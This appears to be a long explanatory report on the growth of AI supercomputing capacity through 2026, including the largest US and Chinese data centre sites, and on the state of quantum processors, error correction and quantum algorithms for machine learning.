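Pilz and colleagues estimate that the 16-bit speed of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7. This growth came from two annual 1.6-fold increases, one in the number of chips (interval 1.5 to 1.8) and one in the speed of each chip (1.5 to 1.7).

The speed of the fastest machine grew more slowly. Summit led in January 2019, and xAI's Colossus led in March 2025 with 200,000 Nvidia chips. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips as Summit, each about 7.9 times as fast, making it 57 times as fast overall. The top speed therefore grew 1.9-fold a year over those six years and two months. A footnote in the paper gives Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a misprint for 3.5 × 10^18, as the paper's table of leading machines confirms.

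| Date | Fastest known machine | Chips | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit (US government) | 28,000 | 3.5 |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight (China) | 108,000 | 6.0 |
| June 2022 | Frontier (US government) | 38,000 | 14.4 |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | 25,000 | 24.3 |
| March 2025 | Colossus (xAI) | 200,000 | 198 |

The two growth rates differ because Summit, which started operating in 2018, is not among the 57 machines used to calculate the higher rate. Summit was far faster than most of the clusters that opened in 2019 and 2020, so the higher rate starts from a lower level. Pilz and colleagues note that several machines from 2017 and 2018 were well above the trend they found for later years, and they were unsure whether they had missed others.

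Most of the increase in the record also came at the end. It rose sevenfold between January 2019 and June 2024, or 1.4-fold a year, and then eightfold in nine months. The figure of 2.5 describes well how fast companies scaled up their new clusters, but it would be misleading to read it as steady progress by the fastest machine.

Pilz, Rahman and colleagues calculate in *AI Supercomputers* that the computation for training GPT-3, which took two weeks in 2020, would take less than two hours on Colossus. OpenAI could not have trained GPT-3 that quickly, because each training step had at most 3.2 million tokens, or only 16 for each of Colossus's chips.

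Costs and electricity use grew almost as fast as speed. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the leading clusters' hardware costs rose 1.9-fold a year and their power needs 2.0-fold, while speed per watt rose 1.34-fold. Owners seldom publish these figures, so the researchers calculated most of them from the type and number of chips. For Colossus, with chips that use up to 700 watts each, the power estimate is

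200,000 × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.10 = 313 megawatts

The factor of 2.03 covers the other equipment in the servers and the network, and 1.10 covers cooling and losses in power conversion. The researchers used 2.03 for every type of chip, although the real value varies. Their cost estimates are rougher because large buyers negotiate discounts in private. They expect 90% of the estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost.

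### From public to private ownership

In 2019, governments and universities owned about 60% of the capacity in the dataset and companies about 40%. By 2025, companies owned about 80% and the public sector about 15%, with the rest jointly owned. Pilz and colleagues consider this shift one of their most reliable findings, despite the dataset's low coverage. Companies publish details of their machines less often than governments do, so the true company share was probably higher.

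The fastest company clusters grew 2.7-fold a year, and the fastest public ones grew 1.9-fold. As a result, El Capitan, the leading public machine in the data, had 22% of Colossus's 16-bit speed.

This gap is due more to spending than to technology. Pilz and colleagues estimate that El Capitan's hardware cost $600 million and Colossus's cost $7 billion. Colossus therefore cost almost 12 times as much for 4.5 times the speed. National laboratories often pay less per chip than companies do, and both costs are uncertain, but there is no sign that the government bought inefficient hardware.

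According to Pilz and colleagues, GPT-3 and the products that followed it attracted investment, which paid for larger clusters. The models trained on those clusters then attracted more users and more investment. Companies also needed many clusters to serve those users, whereas a government typically builds a few machines for research.

Academic researchers can still rent company clusters through cloud services, but renting more than a few thousand chips is usually too expensive for them, even for a short time. Governments have also lost information about the computing power in their own countries, which is why Pilz and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report their largest clusters.

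### The extrapolation to 2030

Pilz and colleagues also projected the trends forward from Colossus in March 2025, using the annual growth rates for speed, chips, power and cost. The third column gives the total 16-bit speed as an equivalent number of H100s.

| Date | 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Chips | Power | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (Colossus) | 2 × 10^20 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
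| June 2026 | 5 × 10^20 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2028 | 3 × 10^21 | 3 million | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| June 2030 | 2 × 10^22 | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

At the 2.7-fold rate for company clusters, the leading machine would reach about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s in June 2030 instead of 2 × 10^22.

Pilz and colleagues thought the chips and the money would probably be available. They estimated that manufacturers would make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips a year by 2030, so one machine with 2 million chips would take between 1% and 27% of a year's output. The data centre would cost about $90 billion on top of the hardware. That is a large sum for a single project, but Microsoft had already announced that it would spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Amazon over $100 billion.

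They considered electricity the main obstacle. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and no known industrial site used that much. They expected companies to respond by spreading training runs over several sites.

### The largest sites in late 2026

Growth has so far been faster than the extrapolation. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest site doubled every seven months after Colossus opened in the summer of 2024, or grew 3.3-fold a year. It reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025, 470,000 in December and 760,000 in May 2026. The May figure was already about 50% above the extrapolation for June.

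Epoch AI defines H100-equivalents by peak speed at 8 bits, while the extrapolation uses 16 bits. This makes little difference for Nvidia's chips, which are about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

The five largest sites are all in the United States, according to figures Epoch AI published at the end of November 2026. The power figures cover only the computing equipment, not cooling.

| Site | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents | Power (MW) |
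|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

New Carlisle uses more power than Abilene but has less computing capacity, because it runs on Amazon's own chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's latest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site doubled every ten months, growing 2.3-fold a year. Higher efficiency accounts for the remaining growth in computing capacity, about 1.4-fold a year.

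These figures are estimates from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Where the number of chips is unknown, researchers infer a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives a margin of error of a factor of 1.4 for about 80% of the power estimates. The figures can also change abruptly. A few days before the November update, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter less than the updated figure.

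At 0.989 petaflop/s per H100-equivalent, Colossus 2 has a 16-bit peak of about 1,460 exaflop/s. At 40% utilisation, it would deliver 5.0 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, about a thousand times as much as Selene. Sunway OceanLight is a fairer baseline because it was the fastest known machine at 16 bits in 2021. Colossus 2 is about 245 times as fast as OceanLight, which implies threefold growth a year for five years, compared with 1.38-fold a year for the leading TOP500 score.

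No developer is likely to use all of Colossus 2 for one model. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists four users: SpaceXAI itself, the AI developers Anthropic and Reflection, and Cursor, which makes programming software. Epoch AI also counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one site, whether or not a network connects them, so some of the largest sites may contain several separate clusters.

### The worldwide stock of AI chips

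The largest sites hold only a small part of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation, if chips take an average of three months to go from sale to use. Pilz and colleagues projected that a single machine would have the capacity of all 20 million in 2030.

The stock has kept growing quickly in 2026, though more slowly than before. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives 2.6-fold for the most recent year. If that rate held, total sales would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The five sites in the table together have 4.9 million, roughly a tenth of that.

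Given the sales figures, slower growth is to be expected. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, reports that quarterly sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. When sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. The stock could grow 3.3-fold a year only while the surge was still recent.

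Five American cloud companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 63% in early 2024. As ownership has shifted to private companies, it has also become more concentrated in a few very large ones, most of which rent computing power to others.

The best-known AI developers own much less computing power than they use. OpenAI trains and runs models on Oracle's chips in Abilene, and Anthropic uses Amazon's in New Carlisle. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including rented chips, or at most a quarter of what was operating worldwide. A large share of the rest belonged to Google and Meta, which develop their own models but also use AI chips for advertising, search and other services.

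### China's largest sites

In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of AI cluster capacity in March 2025 and China about 15%. The American machines were together 4.8 times as fast as the Chinese ones at 16 bits, but the ratio was 7.7 in H100-equivalents, which Pilz and colleagues based here on the lowest precision each chip supports. Chips that gain no speed from 8-bit numbers rate lower in that unit.

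The gap between the largest individual sites is wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei data centre campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They used satellite images to identify four buildings with dense cooling equipment and estimated that these could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower helped them determine that three of the buildings were in use. They expected the fourth to open by December.

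They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that Horinger had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equal to about 0.76 H100s, and 8,000 of an older type. The total was about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye calculated that this was 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. With the higher estimate for Colossus 2 from the end of November, it is 5.5%.

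It is uncertain which Chinese site is the largest. Cottier and Bye think that Huawei's campus in Wuhu and a site run by the data centre company VNET in Ulanqab probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. An earlier table from Epoch AI lists Alibaba's site in Zhangbei at 130,000 H100-equivalents, which would be 9% of Colossus 2. Each of these sites would be less than a fifth the size of Fairwater Atlanta, the fifth-largest American site.

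Chinese AI companies have much larger machines than the TOP500 list shows. LineShine's peak 16-bit performance equals that of about 11,000 H100s, so Horinger has roughly seven times its capacity for training. Cottier and Bye attribute China's lag behind the largest American sites to US export controls, which have left Huawei's chips slower and less efficient than Nvidia's. They expect Horinger to remain far behind the Colossus site until at least 2028, despite China's abundant electricity.

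## The quantum processors of 2021

IBM's Eagle had 127 qubits, almost twice as many as the company's previous largest processor. Because of errors, its calculations could use only a few of them well. Other groups worked with fewer qubits in 2021 but learned more about correcting errors, and error correction has since become the main measure of progress.

### How Eagle works

Each of Eagle's qubits is a transmon, a small superconducting circuit that IBM cools to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. The circuit contains a Josephson junction, a thin barrier between two superconductors, which makes the steps between its energy levels unequal. A microwave pulse of the right frequency can therefore move the circuit between its two lowest levels, which represent 0 and 1, without reaching higher ones.

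Running a circuit takes four steps:

1. The control system sets every qubit to 0.
2. It sends microwave pulses that act as gates. For a gate on two qubits, it drives one qubit at its neighbour's frequency, and the neighbour's response depends on the state of the first.
3. It sends a pulse to a resonator beside each qubit. The resonator's frequency shifts slightly depending on the qubit's state, so the returning signal indicates 0 or 1.
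4. It records the 127 results and starts again, because a single run gives only one of many possible outputs. Kahn explains that users repeat a calculation hundreds or thousands of times.

The qubits lie on the corners and edges of a pattern of hexagons, so each connects to only two or three others, with 144 connections in all. IBM sets each qubit's frequency permanently when it makes the chip. If neighbours end up with similar frequencies, a pulse meant for one disturbs the other. IBM chose this sparse layout because having fewer neighbours makes such clashes less likely. In its simulations, the hexagonal layout produced about ten times as many clash-free chips as a square grid.

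The disadvantage is that distant qubits cannot interact directly. The processor has to swap their states from neighbour to neighbour, and each swap usually takes three two-qubit gates. IBM calculated that reproducing one round of gates between all neighbours on a square grid would take 14 layers of gates on the hexagonal layout, eight of them only for swaps.

A large chip also needs wires to the qubits in the middle. Eagle has one chip for the qubits and a second underneath with three layers of metal for the wiring. Vertical metal connections surround the wires and reduce crosstalk, in which a signal for one qubit leaks to another. IBM found high crosstalk in a much smaller share of qubits on Eagle than on the 27-qubit Falcon. Testing all of Eagle's 16,000 pairs of qubits for crosstalk one by one would have taken about 11 days. Several qubits share each set of readout electronics because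 separate equipment for each qubit would have been too bulky for the refrigerator.

### Errors and the number of useful operations

IBM had no figures for Eagle's accuracy or speed when it announced the processor. Eagle's predecessors with the same layout had an average two-qubit gate error of just under 1%, and their best gates had an error of about 0.5% when tested alone. The first Eagle did worse than the latest Falcon because its qubits lost their energy sooner. A third version of Eagle, which IBM described in 2022, kept its qubits' states as long as the best Falcon did.

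Two common measures describe how long a qubit keeps its state. T1 is the typical time before a 1 decays to 0, and T2 is the typical time before the relation between the 0 and 1 parts of a combination becomes random. *Enabling large-scale digital quantum simulations with superconducting qubits* (2026) gives a median T1 of 315 microseconds and a median T2 of 187 microseconds on a later Eagle processor. A two-qubit gate takes roughly half a microsecond, during which a qubit loses about 0.3% of its coherence even if the pulse is perfect.

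If each gate fails with probability *p*, a circuit with *G* gates runs without an error with probability

**(1 − p)^G**

At an error rate of 1% per gate, the chance of running without an error falls to one half after 69 gates. Eagle can run 48 two-qubit gates at once, and a layer of 48 gates has a 62% chance of running without an error. After two layers the chance is 38%, so a computation that uses the whole chip will probably have an error within two layers. A computation on six qubits, with three gates per layer, could run more than 20 layers before its chance fell to one half.

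Quantum volume reflects this limit. It is 2^*n*, where *n* is the largest number of qubits on which the processor can reliably run random circuits with *n* layers. IBM later listed a quantum volume of 64 for Washington, its first Eagle system, which means six qubits and six layers. Each layer pairs up the qubits and applies a random operation to each pair, which can take three two-qubit gates. The full circuit can therefore take 54 gates, plus swaps, which is close to the 69 in the calculation above. Falcon processors had already reached a quantum volume of 128 with only 27 qubits.

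### The other quantum results of 2021

The University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) built Zuchongzhi, a superconducting processor with 66 qubits, and used 56 of them for random circuit sampling. In this test, the processor runs a circuit of randomly chosen gates and returns strings of 0s and 1s, some of which should appear more often than others. The task has no practical use, but it is hard to simulate on an ordinary computer. Zuchongzhi finished in 1.2 hours, and its developers estimated that the fastest supercomputer would need at least eight years. Only about one run in 1,500 was free of errors, so the useful signal was very weak. The developers later repeated the test with 60 qubits and more layers of gates.

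Another USTC team built Jiuzhang 2.0, which sends light through a network of mirrors and beam splitters with 144 channels and detects where the photons come out. It registered up to 113 photons at once. The team estimated that it was 10^24 times as fast as a supercomputer using brute force. However, the machine can perform only this kind of sampling and loses many photons on the way. In 2024, Oh and colleagues used those losses to simulate the largest experiments of this type, and their results matched the ideal output better than the experiments did.

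Researchers at Harvard and MIT arranged up to 256 rubidium atoms with laser beams and used them to study magnetic phases of matter. They set the distances between the atoms and the strength of the lasers, let the atoms interact, and then measured them. The machine had twice as many qubits as Eagle, but it did not run circuits made of gates. This kind of simulator suits physics problems in which particles interact much as its atoms do.

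Google tested whether adding qubits would reduce errors. Its researchers stored one bit of information in a row of qubits, with extra qubits between them to check whether neighbours matched. A majority vote can then correct a few faults, as it can with several copies of a message. When the researchers increased the number of qubits from 5 to 21, the error rate per round of checks fell more than a hundredfold, and the improvement lasted for 50 rounds. But each version of the experiment protected against only one of the two basic kinds of error, either a flip between 0 and 1 or a change in the relation between them, and a useful logical qubit needs protection against both at once.

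Honeywell corrected both kinds of error on a processor with ten ions, held in place by electric fields. Seven ions stored one logical qubit and three carried out the checks. Over several rounds of checks, a conventional computer worked out the corrections while the calculation was still running. The hardware was not yet good enough to get the full benefit of correction, because the checks themselves added errors. Honeywell's quantum division became part of a new company, Quantinuum, at the end of 2021.

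### Could ordinary computers simulate Eagle?

IBM said that Eagle marked the point where quantum circuits "cannot be reliably simulated exactly on a classical computer", as insideHPC's *IBM Unveils 127-Qubit Quantum Processor* (2021) reported. Kahn noted that the company had not run any test to demonstrate this. IBM based its claim on the fact that each additional qubit doubles the memory needed for a reliable simulation.

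A full description of *n* qubits lists one number for each of the 2^*n* possible outputs. Each number has two parts of 8 bytes, so the total is

**memory = 2^n × 16 bytes**

A full description of the state of 48 qubits takes 4 pebibytes (PiB, 2^50 bytes each), which fits into Fugaku's memory of about 4.85 PiB. A description of 49 qubits takes 8 PiB and does not fit. Halving the precision would make room for only one more qubit. Even 20 million H100s with 80 gigabytes each, comparable to all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025, could hold a description of only 56 qubits. A description of Eagle's 127 qubits would fill the memory of 5 × 10^23 machines like Fugaku.

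IBM was therefore right about the full description, but a simulation rarely needs one. Several methods calculate only what the question requires:

- **Tensor networks** represent each gate as a small table of numbers and combine the tables step by step. The cost depends on the largest table that appears along the way, which can be much smaller than the full description.
- **Stabiliser methods** handle Clifford circuits, which use a restricted set of gates. A short list of rules describes the state exactly, even for thousands of qubits. Each gate outside the set, such as a T gate, multiplies the work.
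- **Approximate methods** drop numbers that hardly affect the answer. They work especially well if the real processor is noisy, because the simulation has to be only as accurate as the processor.

#### Google's circuit on the Sunway supercomputer

In 2019, Google's Sycamore processor sampled a random circuit on 53 qubits a million times in 200 seconds. Google estimated that Summit, then the fastest supercomputer, would need 10,000 years for the same task. IBM replied that Summit could do it in two and a half days by storing the full quantum state on its disks.

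In 2021 a Chinese team used a tensor network on the new Sunway supercomputer and reported a time of 304 seconds. The full description would have needed 128 PiB, about 26 times Fugaku's memory. The team avoided storing it by slicing, which means fixing some of the connections between tables at 0 or 1, calculating each combination separately and adding the results. Each slice fits on a small part of the machine, so nearly 42 million cores could work in parallel with little communication.

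The comparison with Google was not quite fair, because the simulated outputs were correlated and Sycamore's were independent. Pan, Chen and Zhang fixed this the same year with a different method, which produced a million independent outputs in about 15 hours on 512 GPUs. The estimate of 10,000 years was too high by a factor of millions because it assumed a particular method of simulation.

#### The "utility" experiment on Eagle

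The dispute over Eagle itself came in 2023. In *Evidence for the utility of quantum computing before fault tolerance*, Kim, Eddins and colleagues (2023) used the processor to simulate a grid of tiny magnets, one for each of its 127 qubits, and measured how their magnetisation changed over time. The largest circuits had 60 layers with 2,880 two-qubit gates. At an error rate of 1% per gate, such a circuit would run without error about three times in 10^13 attempts.

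Kim and colleagues measured the noise on the chip, repeated the experiment with the noise deliberately increased, and extrapolated from the trend to estimate the result without noise. This works for averages over many runs, such as the magnetisation, but cannot correct the output of any single run. They checked the method on circuits that ordinary computers could solve exactly, then applied it to harder ones. Two standard approximate methods failed on the harder circuits, and the team presented its results as evidence that a noisy processor could already be useful.

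Two replies appeared about two weeks later. In one, Tindall and colleagues used a tensor network with the same hexagonal pattern as the chip. Any closed loop in that pattern contains at least 12 qubits, so each small part of the network looks like a tree, which is easy to compute. The results were more accurate than Eagle's, and the method could also handle an infinitely large grid. The sparse layout that IBM had chosen to reduce errors also made the processor easier to simulate.

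Begušić and Chan (2023), in *Fast classical simulation of evidence for the utility of quantum computing*, traced the quantity to be measured backwards through the circuit, dropping the smallest terms. On one core of a laptop, this method finished much faster than Eagle had, and its results agreed well with the extrapolated measurements.

Kim and colleagues had claimed only to exceed "brute-force classical computation", so neither reply contradicted the wording of their paper. The replies confirmed that Eagle's results were fairly accurate, which was an achievement with so many gates. But after them, there was no practical reason to use Eagle for this problem.

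#### IBM's advantage claim of 2026

In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago likewise reported sampling a circuit that ordinary computers could not simulate. The circuit had a line of 70 qubits, 70 layers of two-qubit gates and 468 T gates, too many for stabiliser methods to simulate. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* presented the experiment as one of three demonstrations of quantum advantage, meaning a result that ordinary computers could not produce.

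Manabe, Gu and Pan simulated the experiment the next month (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026). Storing the full quantum state would have taken the memory of 3.5 million Fugaku supercomputers, so they worked along the row from one qubit to the next. Neighbours interact only in every second layer, so 35 gates link each pair, and each gate passes on a single label, 0 or 1. The largest table therefore has 2^35 entries, takes up 256 gibibytes and fits on eight H100s. Using 256 H100s, the team calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 published outputs in 37.3 minutes, compared with the 16.1 minutes the quantum processor took to produce them.

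Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) joined the ends of the row in a revised version of *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, making a ring of 64 qubits with 73 layers. Splitting the ring in two means cutting it in two places, across 73 gates, so the largest table would exceed even the full description of 64 qubits. Manabe and colleagues agree that their method cannot handle the new circuit. The revised claim is stronger than the original, but it depends on nobody finding a better method, and Martiel and colleagues expect simulation times to change.

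These cases suggest that the number of qubits determines very little about how hard a processor is to simulate. The depth of the circuit, the connections between the qubits and the amount of noise also matter. The Eagle of 2021 would have had to run deep circuits accurately to be too hard to simulate, and its errors of around 1% prevented it from doing so across the whole chip.

### IBM's roadmap after Eagle

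Yirka (2021), in *IBM announces development of 127-qubit quantum processor*, reported that IBM planned to follow Eagle with the 433-qubit Osprey and the 1,121-qubit Condor, and IBM suggested that Condor would bring quantum advantage in 2023.

| Processor | Announced | Qubits |
|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | 2020 | 65 |
| Eagle | 2021 | 127 |
| Osprey | 2022 | 433 |
| Condor | 2023 | 1,121 |
| Heron | 2023 | 133 |
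| Nighthawk | 2025 | 120 |
| Nighthawk r3 | 2026 | 520 |

IBM built Osprey and Condor on schedule, but they were not as useful as predicted. Condor had more qubits than Osprey but performed about as well, so it could not run longer circuits. At a fixed error rate, adding qubits adds errors to every layer of a circuit.

IBM presented Condor and Heron at the same event, and based later processors on Heron. Data Center Dynamics' *IBM announces new quantum processors and systems* reports that, according to IBM, Heron performs three to five times better than Eagle. Heron's tunable couplers can switch off the interaction between neighbouring qubits when no gate is using it. This reduces the unwanted interactions that had made a dense layout impractical, and Nighthawk returned to a square grid. According to The Quantum Insider's *IBM Announces Nighthawk And Latest Heron Are Now Available*, Nighthawk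 has 218 couplers for its 120 qubits, an average of 3.6 connections per qubit, compared with 2.3 on Eagle.

In November 2026, IBM (2026) described Nighthawk as its most powerful quantum chip yet, although it has fewer qubits than Eagle. A few days later, the company announced a 520-qubit version designed to run 10,000 operations accurately. クラウド Watch's *IBM、520量子ビットの次世代量子プロセッサー「IBM Quantum Nighthawk r3」を発表* (2026) reports that IBM intends to connect two of them in 2027 to make a system with more than 1,000 qubits. The system would come four years after Condor but have much better qubits.

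Error rates on IBM's processors have fallen by a factor of five or six since the first Eagle. Martiel and colleagues used a rate of 0.18% per two-qubit gate to model their chip. At that rate, ignoring other sources of error, a circuit can have 385 gates and still have an even chance of running without an error, up from 69. A circuit with 10,000 gates would still have 18 errors on average, so accurate results would require much better gates, or methods such as extrapolation and rejecting faulty runs.

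### Logical qubits and error rates in late 2026

Longer calculations need error correction. The strength of a code is its distance *d*, the smallest number of errors that can change the stored information without being noticed. If the physical error rate is below the code's threshold,

**logical error rate ∝ (physical error rate / threshold)^((d + 1) / 2)**

Each increase of two in the distance then divides the logical error rate by the same factor.

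Quantinuum holds the best published record in this comparison. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used Helios, a processor with 98 barium ions. Their smallest code was the same type as Honeywell's in 2021. They stored one logical qubit for 20 rounds of checks, read it out and counted how often the result was wrong.

| Distance | Ions per logical qubit | Trials | Failures | Logical error per round |
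|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10^-4 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10^-5 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10^-6 |

The error rate fell about twelvefold with each step, partly because the team dealt with leakage. An ion leaks when it leaves the two energy levels that represent 0 and 1, and it then spoils every gate it takes part in. The team used lasers to return such ions to those levels between operations, which reduced the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5.

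*A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) gives the lowest failure rate, 0.0005%, for storing a qubit for one round of checks. The estimate is based on only three failures, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. Calculating with logical qubits is harder. Lavasani and colleagues measured an error rate of 7 × 10^-5 for each random operation on two logical qubits at distance 5, and Helios has too few ions to test such operations at distance 7.

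Google showed in 2024 that larger codes can reduce both kinds of error. On its 105-qubit Willow chip, a distance-7 code had an error rate of 1.4 × 10^-3 per round, and each step up in distance reduced errors 2.1-fold. USTC reported a 1.4-fold reduction on a later Zuchongzhi processor in 2025. The Harvard group, by then using up to 448 atoms and running circuits with gates, also reduced errors about 2.1-fold.

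Small differences in this factor greatly change the size of a useful machine. A calculation might require a logical error rate of 3 × 10^-9 per round. If Quantinuum's twelvefold improvement continued, a distance-13 code with 253 ions per logical qubit would be enough. At Google's 2.1-fold rate, the code would need distance 43 and about 3,700 physical qubits per logical qubit. Nobody has tested codes of either size, and new sources of error may appear in larger machines.

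Superconducting processors are much faster, however. Willow completes a round of checks in about a microsecond. Quantinuum's fastest decoders, the programs that work out the corrections, take a few hundred microseconds per round, and Lavasani and colleagues describe them as ten times as fast as the checks. A round on Helios must therefore take several milliseconds. A hundred million rounds would take Willow less than two minutes and Helios more than three days. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*, identifies speed as Quantinuum's main remaining constraint.

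The number of logical qubits is a poor measure unless the level of protection is also given. Quantinuum advertised 48 error-corrected logical qubits on Helios in 2025, but the machine can fit only one at distance 7. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) describes an intermediate option that stores two logical qubits in 20 ions, not counting those used for checks. Going from 10 to 20 ions cut the error rate per round by a factor of 4.5.

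IBM's 70 logical qubits in the July experiment had even weaker protection, because the code detected errors but did not correct them. The researchers discarded every run in which it found an error, and in the revised experiment they kept about one run in 2,600. Discarding the other runs lowered the effective gate error tenfold, to 0.02%, but the share of discarded runs grows rapidly with the size of the circuit. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot scale indefinitely.

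For error correction, IBM is developing codes that store several logical qubits together. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *MTN’s best of 2026, no.9* (2026), one such code would need 288 physical qubits for 12 logical ones, compared with nearly 3,000 in the type of code Google uses. The IBM code requires direct links between distant qubits, which IBM has tested on an experimental chip called Loon. The estimate assumes a physical error rate of 0.1%, but Loon's median is about 0.3%.

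IBM's next major goal is Starling, planned for 2029. EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits* reports that Starling should perform 100 million operations. To have an even chance of finishing without an error, it would need an error rate of at most about 7 per billion operations, 10,000 times lower than the rate Quantinuum measured for logical operations in 2026.

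## Whether quantum processors can add to training capacity

Quantum processors have so far added no useful capacity for training large AI models, and none of the algorithms proposed for this is likely to change that within a few years. Most of these algorithms either assume that the data are already in quantum form or save too few steps to make up for slow quantum operations. Quantum processors are more promising for studying quantum systems, and a 2026 result suggests that they could greatly reduce the memory needed for simpler kinds of machine learning.

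### What training would require

Training a language model involves reading in text, adjusting the model's parameters thousands of times and returning the finished values. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) estimates how fast a future quantum computer could do such basic work and compares it with a single chip like Nvidia's A100. The paper assumes a quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits, 10 microseconds per logical operation and direct connections between all qubits, which is far beyond any machine of 2026.

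| | One A100-type chip | Future quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Data in or out (gigabits/s) | 10,000 | 1 |
| 16-bit multiplications per second | 1.95 × 10^14 | 10,500 |

Multiplication is slow because error-corrected qubits need specially prepared states for it, and each multiplication uses up 200 of them. One multiplier takes about 474 logical qubits, most of them for preparing these states, and needs 200 operations in a row. The machine has room for 21 multipliers:

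21 / (200 × 10^-5 seconds) = 10,500 multiplications per second

Training GPT-3 took about 1.6 × 10^23 multiplications, so running the usual training program on this machine would take 470 billion years. A quantum computer could help only by running an algorithm that needs vastly fewer steps.

Moving the parameters in and out would also take too long. GPT-3's parameters fill 2.8 × 10^12 bits, which the machine could load in 47 minutes. Training took at least 94,000 steps, and loading and reading out the parameters at every step would take more than 16 years.

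Quantum algorithms can store numbers as amplitudes, which determine how likely each measurement result is. A state of 38 qubits has 2^38, or 275 billion, amplitudes, enough to store all of GPT-3's parameters. But measuring the state destroys it and gives only 38 bits. To recover all the parameters, the machine would have to prepare and measure the same state billions of times.

*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that broad practical uses, such as chemistry, will need between 10^9 and 10^12 quantum operations. GPT-3's training text has 300 billion tokens of about 16 bits each, or about 4.8 × 10^12 bits. At one operation per bit, a machine limited to 10^12 operations could read only about a fifth of the text.

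### Quantum linear algebra

The HHL algorithm, which Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd published in 2009, solves linear equations of the form A**x** = **b**. It works in four steps:

1. The computer encodes the numbers in **b** as the amplitudes of a quantum state.
2. It applies operations based on the matrix A. These split the state into components that A only stretches or shrinks, and record each component's stretching factor in extra qubits.
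3. It divides each component by its factor. This step can fail, in which case the computer starts again.
4. The amplitudes of the final state are proportional to the solution **x**.

For *N* equations, the running time grows as log(*N*) × κ² × *s*² / ε, where *s* is the number of non-zero entries in each row of the matrix A, ε is the permitted error, and κ is the condition number, which measures how unevenly A stretches different vectors. The best general classical methods take time proportional to *N*. For 175 billion equations, the base-2 logarithm is only 37, so the possible speedup is very large.

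*The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for a quantum advantage in solving systems of linear equations. The matrix must be sparse or highly structured, so that the computer can generate its entries quickly instead of loading them one by one. The vector **b** on the right-hand side of the equations must be easy to prepare, and the condition number must stay small as the problem grows, although newer algorithms relax the last requirement in some cases. Users can quickly extract only a few properties of the solution. With simple repeated measurement, estimating one property to within 1% takes on the order of 10,000 runs, and reading out all *N* entries of the solution takes at least *N* measurements.

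Training data fit these conditions poorly, because a collection of text has no short formula that generates it. Researchers have proposed quantum random-access memory (QRAM), which would look up many stored items at once in superposition. Jaques and Rattew (2023) argue in *QRAM* that most designs need active control of the whole memory during each query, and that the same control hardware could often finish just as fast by running a highly parallel classical algorithm. They found no convincing design that avoids active control.

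#### Applying HHL to neural networks

HHL handles linear equations, but the updates that train a neural network are non-linear. *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) converts them to linear equations using Carleman linearisation. Suppose a model has one parameter, *u*, and each training step replaces it with 0.9*u* + 0.05*u*². Treating *u*² as a second variable, *v*, turns the rule into 0.9*u* + 0.05*v*, which is linear. The update for *v* then contains *u*³ and *u*⁴, so the method keeps adding variables up to a cutoff.

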